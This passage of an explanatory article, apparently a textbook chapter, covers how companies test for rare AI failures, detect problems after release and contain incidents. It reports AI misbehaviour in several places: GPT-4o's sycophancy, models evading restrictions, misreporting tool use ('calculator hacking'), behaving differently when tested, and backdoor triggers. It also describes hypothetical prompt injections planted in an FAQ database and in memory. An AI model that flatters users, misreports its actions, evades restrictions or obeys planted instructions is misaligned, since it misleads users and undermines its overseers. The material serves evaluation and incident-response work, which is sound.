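Sycophancy was common enough for a handful of testers to sense it. Rare failures are a different problem, because even a large test may contain none. If a system fails at a rate p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians find the 95% upper bound by asking which failure rate would give a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

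This is called the rule of three. The table applies it to a product, assuming 10 million responses a day and one minute for a person to check each test answer.

| Tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures a day this still allows | Time to check the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 50 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 500 hours |
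| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 10 | 50,000 hours |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but a company that has run 3,000 tests without a failure can't rule out 10,000 failures a day.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and that the grader notices every failure. Asking 30 questions 100 times each produces 3,000 tests but covers only 30 situations. If the grader catches half of all failures, the company needs twice as many tests with no detected failures to establish the same bound.

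The most important assumption is that the tests resemble real use. Suppose 1% of the shop's customers ask about returning a gift without a receipt, the assistant gets 20% of those questions wrong, and the test set contains none of them. The real failure rate is then at least 0.2%, twice the 0.1% upper bound calculated from 3,000 clean tests. Running 3 million more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal these errors. A backdoor is the extreme case, because ordinary tests are very unlikely to include its trigger phrase.

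In tests where GPT-5.6 often tried to get around restrictions, GPT-6 Astra sometimes made no attempts. Six days after publishing these results, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Testers can learn more from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), by a team mainly at Anthropic, presents a method for this. An ordinary test samples one answer to each prompt and records a pass or a failure. But a prompt that passes once may still produce the bad behaviour in, say, one answer out of 500. Jones and colleagues call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability.

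The forecaster first collects perhaps 1,000 test prompts and estimates the elicitation probability of each, either by sampling many answers or by calculating it from the probabilities the model assigns to words. Each probability p becomes a score:

score = −log(−log p)

The forecaster then keeps only the ten highest scores and plots them against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes such as record floods, suggests that under fairly general conditions these points should lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast of the worst prompt's score among 10,000 or 100,000 prompts.

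Suppose the worst of 1,000 test prompts has an elicitation probability of 1%, and the tenth worst, which marks the top 1 in 100, has one of 0.1%. Using natural logarithms, −log p falls from 6.9 to 4.6 between the top 1 in 100 and the top 1 in 1,000, so it shrinks by a factor of 1.5. On a straight line, it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then have an elicitation probability of about 4.6%, and the worst of 100,000 about 13%. A company that saw no failures in its test could still expect some users to hit prompts that fail fairly often. (The real method fits the line to all ten points.)

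Many small probabilities can also add up. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63%. The forecasts can estimate this combined risk too.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, and on system prompts that might lead a model to choose actions such as seeking power. In the first set of experiments, they used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. A company that relies on a forecast that is too low may release an unsafe product.

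A tenfold error is large, but forecasts of one failure a day and 10,000 a day call for different decisions even if both are off by that much. The method has more serious limits. With only ten points, an unlucky sample can tilt the whole line. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific output, which is easier to calculate than the chance of any harmful answer. A smaller experiment with a broader measure also gave accurate forecasts, however. The method also assumes that test prompts come from the same mix as real ones, so it doesn't solve the problem of the missing gift questions.

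Newer methods can estimate small probabilities with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes making a deliberately unsafe version of a model, sampling its answers, and correcting for how much more likely each answer is in the unsafe version than in the original. With this technique, called importance sampling, 500 samples were enough to estimate failure probabilities of around one in 10,000 for a given prompt. Ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 answers to produce one failure on average.

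### Replaying past conversations

To make tests resemble real use, a company can have a new model continue real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The team randomly samples recent conversations, removes identifying information, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. An automatic audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders count the known kinds. After release, the team repeats the same count on live conversations to check its forecasts.

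*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a test of a replay method on about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5. For types of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's older test, which uses conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly, got 7 of 13 right (54%). The replay's forecast rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour really occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15.

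Some forecasts were much worse. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search, a behavior called "calculator hacking", 1.7 times in 100,000 replies. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live system. Those differences should be fixable, and without them the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

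For GPT-5.4, the replay also failed to beat a simple forecast that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model. The replay did better in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed substantially, but worse in most of the others. A company most needs to know about large changes, but it can't tell in advance which categories will have them.

Models also rarely recognise replayed conversations as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled about 5% of both the real and the replayed conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, conventional evaluations will overstate how well it behaves in use.

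The method can't detect failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI. At 10 million responses a day, a failure at that rate would still occur 50 times a day. New kinds of misbehaviour are harder to find than known ones. With about 700,000 replies, Williams and colleagues could rule out only new kinds more common than about one in 35,000, because they assumed that the audit reliably finds a problem only if the problem appears at least ten times. The sample also leaves out business accounts and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, so the clothing shop would need to replay its own conversations. If it replayed 20,000 and found no failures, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.015% on the failure rate.

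Outside testers have no access to private conversations, but they can use public collections such as WildChat, which dates from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with 100,000 WildChat conversations, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data.

By July 2026, OpenAI was publishing these forecasts with new models. For GPT-5.6, it predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, judged the rate acceptable and released the model. It could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the replay software. That is a significant gap, because one of the method's main attractions is that its forecasts can be checked against real use.

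A replay would probably have exposed the GPT-4o update, because the flattery was common in ordinary conversations. But someone would still have had to grade the replies for flattery, or the audit would have had to flag it as a problem. The method also tests only one reply at a time. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from simulating several turns when measuring how often known misbehaviour occurs, but that finding is little guide to how months of agreement affect a lonely user.

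### Longer testing or earlier release

OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o failure that "our evals won't catch everything" and that real use helps reveal subtle problems. This is true in general, because users ask things no tester imagined and change their habits when a product gains new abilities, and attackers adapt to its defences. Under the rule of three, each tenfold reduction in the bound on the failure rate also takes ten times as many tests without a failure.

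The problem with the GPT-4o update, however, could have been found before release. Testers had noticed something wrong, a test for sycophancy was feasible, and OpenAI's own guidelines described the behaviour as undesirable. A week of testing for sycophancy would probably have been more useful than another million general prompts.

Delay also has drawbacks, especially when the new version fixes something. The version that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was still sycophantic, and each extra month of testing its less sycophantic successor, GPT-5, which arrived in August, would have left users with the older model for another month. Longer testing is therefore most justified when the current version works well and a failure in the new one would be hard to reverse, as with an agent that can send money or delete files. It is less justified for a change of tone that the company can undo in a day.

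A slower rollout is a possible compromise. OpenAI had about 500 million weekly users at the time and took two days to release the update to everyone. If it had stopped at 1% until Sunday, the update would have reached about 5 million people at most. But the A/B test had already been a small release, and the people in it liked the update. A pause helps only if the company uses it to investigate the testers' concerns, for example by grading a few thousand live answers for flattery.

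## Noticing a failure after release

A staged rollout limits the harm from a faulty version only if someone notices the fault before the rollout finishes. Other faults appear long after a release, when an engineer changes a server or a stranger plants a web page for the system to read. Companies learn about bad answers from six main sources.

| Source | Usual speed | Common false alarms | What it tends to miss |
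|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks on live outputs | Seconds to an hour | Unusual but correct answers | Fluent errors that no check covers |
| Repeated test prompts | Minutes to a day | Random variation, harmless changes | Faults that affect few requests |
| Ratings | Hours for a large product, months for a small one | Correct answers that users dislike | Errors that users like or don't notice |
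| User reports | Minutes for obvious faults, weeks for subtle ones | Misunderstandings, rumours, growth in use | Errors that users don't notice |
| Outside researchers | Days to months | Changes that do no harm | Failures in private conversations |
| The press | Hours for public posts, otherwise late | Isolated or provoked examples | Dull or private failures |

Automatic checks are fast because nobody has to read or report anything. A program that compared the clothing shop's answers with its return policy would catch the thirty-day error within seconds, but it might also flag a correct statement that refunds take up to thirty days to arrive.

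*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* found that 11.0% of the generative AI incidents that monitors raised at Microsoft were false alarms, compared with 6.6% of those that people reported. In other cloud services, the figure for monitors was 3.8%. One monitor raised an incident if more than 4% of a service's calls failed within an hour. A lower threshold would catch more faults but produce more false alarms.

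Staff resolved incidents faster when a monitor had detected them, partly because the alert often linked to a troubleshooting guide. Another reason may be that monitors detect the simpler problems, such as failed calls, while people have to find the bad answers. The data end in February 2024, when many of the services were still in development or preview, so today's monitors may be better.

### Three overlapping faults in Claude

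In August and September 2025, three faults in the servers and software that run Anthropic's Claude models made some answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how the faults overlapped.

The first began on August 5, when Anthropic's systems sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Anthropic had set up those servers for an upcoming version that could handle a million tokens at once, and ordinary requests got worse answers there. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests among its servers sent many more to the wrong ones. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31.

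About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. A low error rate can affect many users when each sends many messages. If each message had an independent 1% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 36 messages would have about a 30% chance of being affected. The real messages weren't independent, because Anthropic's routing was "sticky" and follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first. One user could therefore get a long run of bad answers while a colleague saw nothing wrong. Misrouting was much rarer for customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

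On August 25, Anthropic introduced the second fault with a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The models sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an answer to an English question might have Thai characters in the middle, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change.

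The third fault came from an attempted repair. When Claude chooses its next token, the software first finds the most probable candidates. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that the single most probable token sometimes disappeared at this step, and added a workaround. On August 26, engineers replaced the workaround with what they thought was a proper fix. Removing the workaround exposed a bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the top candidates, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. The bug affected Haiku 3.5, and Anthropic believes it may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12.

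The first fault lasted longest. Anthropic began deploying a fix on September 4, 30 days after the fault started, and finished on its own platforms and Google's on September 16. By contrast, an earlier notice listed a fault in Opus 4 and 4.1 as lasting 56.5 hours (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic status*).

### Why detection took weeks

Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell these reports from the usual variation in feedback. It started investigating in late August, after the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public notice posted on September 9, states that the company had opened an incident the week before. It opened the incident about four weeks after the first fault began.

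Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding assistant might write a faulty line, see the program fail and correct it. This wastes the user's time but may not lower a test score.

Averages can also hide a fault that affects few requests. Suppose a model passes 90% of test questions on healthy servers and 70% on faulty ones. If 0.8% of requests go to faulty servers, the overall pass rate falls only to 89.84%. Nobody would notice that drop in a test of 1,000 questions, because chance typically moves the result by about one percentage point. But if engineers sent 100 of the questions directly to the faulty servers, the 20-point drop would be obvious.

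Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits when its engineers can see users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so the engineers couldn't look at many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce.

The reports were also contradictory. Each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms and at different rates, and many users saw no problem. With the third fault, the same prompt might work once and fail the next time. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change because the change seemed ordinary.

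Anthropic promised to make its evaluations more sensitive, run them continuously on the live systems, and build better tools for investigating users' reports. But something similar happened in spring 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three unrelated product changes each affected a different group of users at different times. Anthropic again said that the early reports were hard to tell from normal variation, and that neither its staff's use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first. These faults were in the Claude Code product, not in the servers, so the 2025 improvements may have worked as intended without covering them.

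### What ratings can reveal

A thumbs-down button seems well suited to catching this kind of fault, because it collects opinions from everyone all the time. The difficulty is that a small fault hardly changes the average. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 2% of the normal answers they rate and 20% of the faulty ones, and are equally likely to rate either kind. These rates are assumed. With a fault in 0.8% of requests, the overall rate is

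0.992 × 2% + 0.008 × 20% = 2.14%

The company has to tell this rise of 0.144 percentage points from chance. The standard error, which measures the typical size of chance variation, is √(0.02 × 0.98 / n) for n rated answers. A cautious company might investigate only when the rate is three standard errors above normal, which happens by chance in about one check out of 740. For the expected rise to be that large, it needs

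n = 9 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.00144² ≈ 85,000 rated answers

Even then, the measured rate has only about a one in two chance of crossing the threshold. With 150,000 rated answers, the chance is about five in six.

When the fault affects 16% of requests, the overall rate rises to 4.88%, and a few hundred rated answers are enough to notice it. The fault is 20 times as common, so the company needs only about 1/400 as many ratings.

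Most users don't rate answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 software developers at Google who used an internal coding assistant, and found that they rated only 0.6% of turns in their conversations. At that rate, 85,000 ratings would require about 14 million answers. A chatbot that gives 10 million answers a day would collect those ratings in a day and a half, but the clothing shop's assistant would take 39 years if it gives 1,000 answers a day.

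This suggests that a large company should notice even a 0.8% fault within days, though Anthropic did not. But the calculation assumes that the normal rate is always exactly 2%. If it drifts between 1.8% and 2.2% as new users arrive or a rival releases a better model, a rate of 2.14% looks normal no matter how many ratings the company collects.

A better method is to compare groups of answers from the same day. If the company records which server produced each answer, it can spot the faulty servers, which get about 20 thumbs-down in 100 ratings instead of 2. But more comparisons mean more false alarms. A company that makes 200 comparisons a day with the three-standard-error threshold should expect a false alarm about every four days.

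### Complaints without a single large fault

In autumn 2025, OpenAI received a growing number of public complaints that its coding agent, Codex, had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that neither the team's own use nor its main product measures showed a problem. A group of engineers still spent a week solely on investigating the complaints. They improved the feedback command so that they could trace a report to the hardware that had produced the answer, and were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

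They found several small faults but no single large one that explained the complaints. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. Codex also became less accurate after repeatedly summarising a long conversation to save space, and this happened in more sessions over time. Another bug made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

Some of the increase in complaints may have been unrelated to these faults. More people were using Codex, more often and with more complicated setups, and when a product's users double, complaints should roughly double even if its quality stays the same. A company can correct for this by counting complaints per thousand answers. But OpenAI would probably have taken longer to find the language bug if it had dismissed the reports because its main measures looked fine.

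### Repeated test prompts and outside monitoring

Both companies also ran tests on their live systems. The Codex team found the weaker machines by testing each type of hardware separately. Outsiders can run a similar test by sending the same prompt to a model every hour and checking whether the output changes.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, along with the probabilities of the most likely tokens. They monitored 189 commercial model services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if it was at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average. Monitoring one model hourly would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's price. However, only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to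 many providers, supplied the probabilities.

A later method needs only the token itself. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, searched for prompts on which two first tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely. Even with its randomness set to the minimum, a model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, so only one of them appears. Daily checks of 53 services over 23 days found eight lasting changes. One is confirmed, because the provider reported in its public log that it had replaced the model with an entirely different one. The other seven are harder to judge because outsiders can't see what the providers did.

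Neither method shows why a model changed or whether its answers got worse. Chauvin and colleagues cite the 2025 Claude faults as a reason for such monitoring, but their method would probably have missed the routing fault at first. The method sends 15 requests per check. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the chance that any of the 15 would have reached a wrong server was about 11%, and one odd reply would not have counted as a change.

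Journalists and users can notice a failure faster when it is public. Grok's posts about South Africa in May 2025 made the news within a day because anyone on X could read them. Few people other than the user see a chatbot's answers in a private conversation, so the press usually hears of a failure there only after many people have complained or someone has been seriously harmed.

### Using AI to review conversations

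Users who don't press a feedback button may still show that they are unhappy. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined 40,000 sessions with a large Chinese AI assistant and found only 65 explicit dislikes, but 10,337 cases of users repeating a question and 4,773 of users rephrasing one. These signals are ambiguous, since someone may repeat a question just to get a second version of a poem. Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the tone of developers' messages and found that about 7% of turns were negative, more than ten times as many as had ratings. People who checked a sample of the negative labels agreed with 85% of them.

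*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), which OpenAI published in January 2026, describes a method that also tries to work out what went wrong. Reasoning models first search past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood gets worse. They then check whether ChatGPT might have caused this, quote the evidence, and group similar cases to find patterns. Conversations with a worsening mood were roughly twice as likely to contain breaches of OpenAI's Model Spec.

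In one case, a user who had felt a strong earthquake asked where it was centred. ChatGPT described a different earthquake and kept repeating its answer when the user objected. In another, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. ChatGPT did not ask what the user meant and wrote a macro that deleted entire rows. A test written in advance might easily have missed the ambiguity in the request, which became apparent only when the user complained about the lost data.

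The method is useful for finding problems that nobody thought to test for, but a doubled rate is a fairly weak signal. Suppose the user's mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and 2% of those contain a breach, compared with 1% of the rest. Then 98% of the conversations the search flags contain no breach, and it misses over 90% of the conversations that do.

The AI reviewers also make mistakes. Sheahan found that more capable models were better at detecting real problems while avoiding false alarms, but other evidence suggests the task is still hard. Hong and colleagues asked 26 models to predict whether users had reacted well or badly to an answer. The most accurate model without special training, Claude Opus 4.7, caught 61.5% of the bad answers and passed 89.1% of the good ones. If 1% of a product's answers were bad, only about one in 19 of that model's warnings would be correct. A company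 could still use the warnings to choose which conversations to examine first, or watch for a sudden rise in their number, but a single warning wouldn't justify withdrawing a model.

### Errors that users don't notice

Looking for unhappy users can miss errors that leave users satisfied. Someone who believes a wrong return deadline may thank the assistant and throw away the receipt. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may be satisfied with subtly wrong code. Sheahan reports that the AI reviewers found some problems users seemed not to have noticed, but only in conversations where the user's mood had worsened for some reason.

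Users may even prefer a harmful answer. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Claude that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. In some, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution or wrote personal messages that users appeared to send word for word. In data from users who had submitted feedback, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. A search for worsening moods might likewise have missed much of GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, because many users were pleased by it.

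To find such errors, a company has to check a random sample of answers against a standard such as the shop's written policy, rather than rely on the user's reaction. The sample has to be large when the problem is rare. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations and found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in fewer than one in 1,000, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain fewer than ten. OpenAI has since described a method called LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth checking.

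### The cost to privacy

All of this involves examining what people wrote in private, and a search for worsening moods deliberately selects conversations in which people are upset. To reduce the intrusion, OpenAI's reviewers use only conversations from users whose settings allow it, and Hong and colleagues used logs from people who had joined a voluntary programme. Sharma and colleagues also limited it by using a tool called Clio, which summarises groups of similar conversations so that researchers don't have to read the originals.

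These protections also leave gaps. If a fault mainly affects customers who have opted out, a review of everyone else's conversations may miss it. Summaries can show that a problem exists without preserving the exact prompt an engineer needs to reproduce it. As a compromise, an automatic reviewer could record only the type of problem, the time and the server, and staff could ask the user's permission before reading the conversation. That would probably have helped Anthropic in August 2025, when the most useful clue was which server had produced the response.

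Outside researchers have to rely on public collections such as WildChat, so they learn much less about agents than about ordinary chat. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that errors in WildChat estimates were about 37 times as large for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tool use, as for other kinds.

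## Containing the failure before its cause is known

Containment means stopping or reducing harm before the cause is known. Once the clothing shop's staff learn that the assistant is quoting the wrong return deadline, they can switch it off or put the right deadline in its system prompt. Brennen, of the US investment firm In-Q-Tel, points out that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks. She concludes that every AI system needs a short-term containment plan before deployment, setting out what to do with the system while the cause is being investigated.

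### The first hours

Someone first has to declare an incident, which tells colleagues to put other work aside. Staff may hesitate because they have seen only a handful of odd answers and don't want to wake an executive over them. Microsoft advises companies not to penalise people who raise the alarm early, because a late alarm can do much more harm than an unnecessary one. This advice is sensible as long as false alarms are fairly rare, since a team that gets one every night will soon ignore them.

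One person, usually called the incident commander, then takes charge. The commander doesn't have to be the best engineer but needs the authority to act on incomplete information. In CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), the commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer carries it out, and legal staff advise. Legal staff are accountable for public statements, and the commander only advises.

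Kumakaw's *Expect the unexpected*, presented at NIST's workshop in May 2026, divides the work of Google's incident team into four parts. The team coordinates by assembling the people it needs under a "single-threaded owner", a business term for someone who works on nothing else. It communicates by keeping one live document as the accurate record and notifying executives. It controls the response by setting priorities and starting new lines of work. It connects by looking for gaps between teams' efforts and for the same problem in other products. Connecting is especially useful with AI because several products may share a model. In a small organization, one person may have to do all four.

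The *AI Incident Response Playbook Template* from Virginia's data governance office (ODGA) gives agencies a timetable. Within an hour, the system's owner should grade the incident, preserve evidence and, if possible, stop a system that is causing material harm to citizens. Within four hours, a wider team should establish the scope of the problem and contain it. Microsoft likewise aims to reduce active harm within an hour. Over the next 24 hours, it looks for related cases and extends its temporary measures, and after that it repairs the source.

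These timetables are realistic only if people have practised. In NIST's workshop abstracts, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services warns that the engineers who know a model's history may never have taken part in an incident response, and he recommends including them in rehearsals.

### Grading severity

A severity grade helps the commander decide how quickly and drastically to act. The grade should reflect how badly the failure hurts each person, how many people it reaches, whether the harm is reversible, and whether the failure is spreading. The table shows an example scale.

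| | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to each person | Annoyance or wasted time | Lost money or exposed personal details | Injury, or loss of a home, liberty or income |
| Reach | Fewer than 10 people | 10 to 999 people | 1,000 people or more |
| Reversibility | The company can put everything right | The company can put some of it right | Nobody can undo it |
| Spread | New cases have stopped | New cases arrive at a steady rate | New cases are becoming more frequent |

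A failure that scores 0 to 2 in total can wait for normal working hours. One that scores 3 to 5 should be contained within an hour, and one that scores 6 to 8 within minutes, even if that means shutting the service down. Suppose the wrong deadline costs several hundred customers a refund, and new cases arrive steadily. The shop can accept late returns, but some customers have already given their jackets away. Each factor scores 1, for a total of 4.

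A medical chatbot that recommended a dangerous dose to one patient would also score 4, with 2 points each for harm and irreversibility. The total is misleading here, so any failure that scores 2 for harm should go into the top grade.

It is easy to underestimate in the first hour how far a fault will spread. A fault that produces 10 bad answers an hour and doubles hourly will produce more than 40,000 an hour after twelve hours. Faults can grow like this when a staged rollout keeps widening or when agents copy a planted instruction into one another's memories. Early on, staff should therefore grade an incident by its worst plausible outcome, and lower the grade if the evidence improves.

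Even a written scale leaves room for judgement. In one of Virginia's examples, a fraud detection system flags 50 legitimate benefit applications and delays them. The template rates this as high severity, the second of three levels. Yet its critical level covers automated decisions that affect citizens' benefits "with significant inaccuracy", so an official could reasonably have chosen either level.

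### Saving evidence without prolonging the harm

Containment can destroy evidence that engineers need later. CoSAI recommends copying evidence, including the model's weights and the database it searches, before containment. Microsoft recommends stopping the harm first and investigating in parallel. The conflict matters if copying is slow. If a product gives 10,000 faulty answers an hour, a ten-minute delay lets through about 1,700 more faulty answers.

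A reasonable compromise is to first copy only what containment would erase, and only if the harm is mild or the copying takes seconds. Companies can avoid most of the conflict by recording the complete prompt, model version and settings, retrieved documents, any tool calls and raw output for every answer. The raw output is essential because the model may not produce the same answer again. Microsoft notes that strict privacy defaults, such as minimal logging, leave investigators with less evidence, so a company should decide what to keep before an incident.

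When a planted memory is suspected, CoSAI's playbook has responders first block access to the suspicious entries and isolate the session. Analysts then examine a copy of the memory, and the entries are deleted only after that. Blocking access first stops the harm almost as quickly as deletion would, and staff can restore the memory if it turns out to be genuine.

### The available containment steps

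The table compares six steps. The speeds are rough and assume that the company already has the necessary controls.

| Step | Speed | Side effects | Evidence it may destroy | When to prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the system prompt | Minutes to hours | May alter unrelated answers and only partly fix the fault | The old prompt, if nobody saved it | A short instruction can correct the fault |
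| Filter outputs | Minutes to hours | Blocks some good answers | The original answers, if logs keep only filtered ones | Software can easily recognise the bad output |
| Limit tools or memory | Minutes | Leaves tasks unfinished or makes answers less personal | Saved memories and records of unfinished tasks | The harm comes from actions or stored notes |
| Switch off a feature | Minutes | Everyone loses the feature | Live examples of the fault | The faults are concentrated in one feature |
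| Roll back | Minutes to a day | Removes improvements and may bring back old faults | The faulty version, if nobody saved it | The fault began with a recent release |
| Shut the service down | Minutes | Everyone loses the service, and agents may stop halfway through tasks | Temporary data on running servers | The harm is severe and no narrower step will stop it |

A prompt change is often the quickest step, and OpenAI used one to reduce GPT-4o's flattery while it prepared a rollback. But it may hide the symptom without fixing the cause. If a shop's AI assistant is using last year's policy, adding the correct sixty-day deadline to the prompt will fix that answer, but the assistant will still give the old delivery charges.

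When faults are rare, a filter can block more good answers than faulty ones. Suppose 1% of answers are faulty, and a filter catches 90% of them but also blocks 2% of the good ones. About two-thirds of the answers it blocks will be good. That may be acceptable for a day if customers whose answers are blocked can reach a person.

With agents, the most urgent task is to stop further actions. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man suggests switching an agent to read-only tools or requiring human approval for important actions, and says containment should be reversible. At NIST's workshop, Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity similarly argued that responders have to restrict an agent's permissions rather than cut off part of a network. If the shop's agent has issued a refund but not yet cancelled the replacement order, shutting it down could leave the customer with both the refund and the replacement.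 Read-only access would stop new refunds while staff finished the task by hand.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has proposed a toolkit that also includes blocking users and limiting how often people can use a model. Tech Policy Press (2024) summarises the toolkit and treats full shutdown as a last resort. Blocking users works well when a few attackers cause the trouble, but it doesn't stop a wrong deadline from appearing in answers to ordinary customers.

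The choice also depends on who controls the system. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) distinguishes the steps open to companies that use a model from those open to its provider. The shop can disable its assistant or disconnect a faulty integration, but the provider has to restore an earlier model or retrain the current one. Tech Policy Press adds that developers have few of these options, if any, once they have published a model's weights. A shop that runs such a model on its own servers can still switch off its assistant.

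### Google's suspension of Gemini's images of people

In February 2024, Google contained a failure in its Gemini chatbot by switching off a single feature, an image generator that could draw people. It had added the feature three weeks earlier. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. The tuning didn't account for requests where a range made no sense, such as those about particular historical settings. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

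Google disabled the feature on February 22, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*, and Raghavan published the explanation the next day. So Google understood the problem at least roughly within about a day, but repairs took far longer. According to Google's *New in Gemini*, images of people began to return in late August, about six months later, initially for paying users in English. By then, Google had a newer image model and had improved its test sets and red teaming. The suspension mainly gave Google time to fix the problem rather than diagnose it.

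Switching off the feature was probably better than the alternatives. A rollback would have had much the same effect, because the feature was only three weeks old. Removing the tuning might have brought back the problems it was meant to prevent, which included violent and sexually explicit images. The suspension denied pictures to people with ordinary requests, but they could still use Gemini for other things.

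Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called some of the responses "completely unacceptable" in a note to staff and promised better launch processes, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2024). *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) describes large companies still pulling AI features within days of launch. A company can do this quickly only if its engineers have built each feature to turn off separately.

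### Why a rollback may not help

Rolling back only the model, prompt or code does not change the documents the system retrieves or the notes it has saved. If the fault is in a document, the earlier version will retrieve the same false text and probably give the same wrong answer.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) gives the example of a hypothetical call centre. An attacker hides an instruction in the FAQ database, telling the centre's AI assistant to say that all returns are free. The assistant does so, the news spreads on social media, and the warehouse can't cope with the returns. The company that built the model finds it working normally, and the company that adapted it finds nothing wrong in its training logs. Unable to find the cause, the call centre's owner temporarily stops using AI.

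An earlier model would have read the same instruction, and might have been more likely to follow it if newer versions had better defences. In the scenario where the response goes well, monitoring software detects the edit and switches to a backup copy of the questions. The assistant keeps working, and the companies adjust its safety training and guardrails only afterwards, to prevent a repeat.

Stored memory causes the same difficulty. If a "Summarize with AI" button plants a false note in an assistant's memory, the assistant will load that note into the user's next conversation whichever model is running. The company could restore everyone's memories from a backup, but users would lose whatever they had legitimately saved since then, and a backup made after the attack would still contain the false note. Blocking the suspicious entries is usually better.

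Under Virginia's template, agencies should roll back a model only if the error followed a model update, and should separately remove affected data from retrieval. An error can follow an update without being caused by it, because an attacker may happen to plant a page on the day of a release. Before starting a slow rollback, engineers can run a few of the failed requests through the earlier version with the current documents and memories. If the earlier version gives the same wrong answers, a rollback is unlikely to help.

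### How many faulty answers get through

Suppose a product handles 1 million requests an hour, and 1% of the answers are faulty, so it gives 10,000 faulty answers an hour. A rollback will fix the fault but takes 24 hours. The number of faulty answers that get through in that time is

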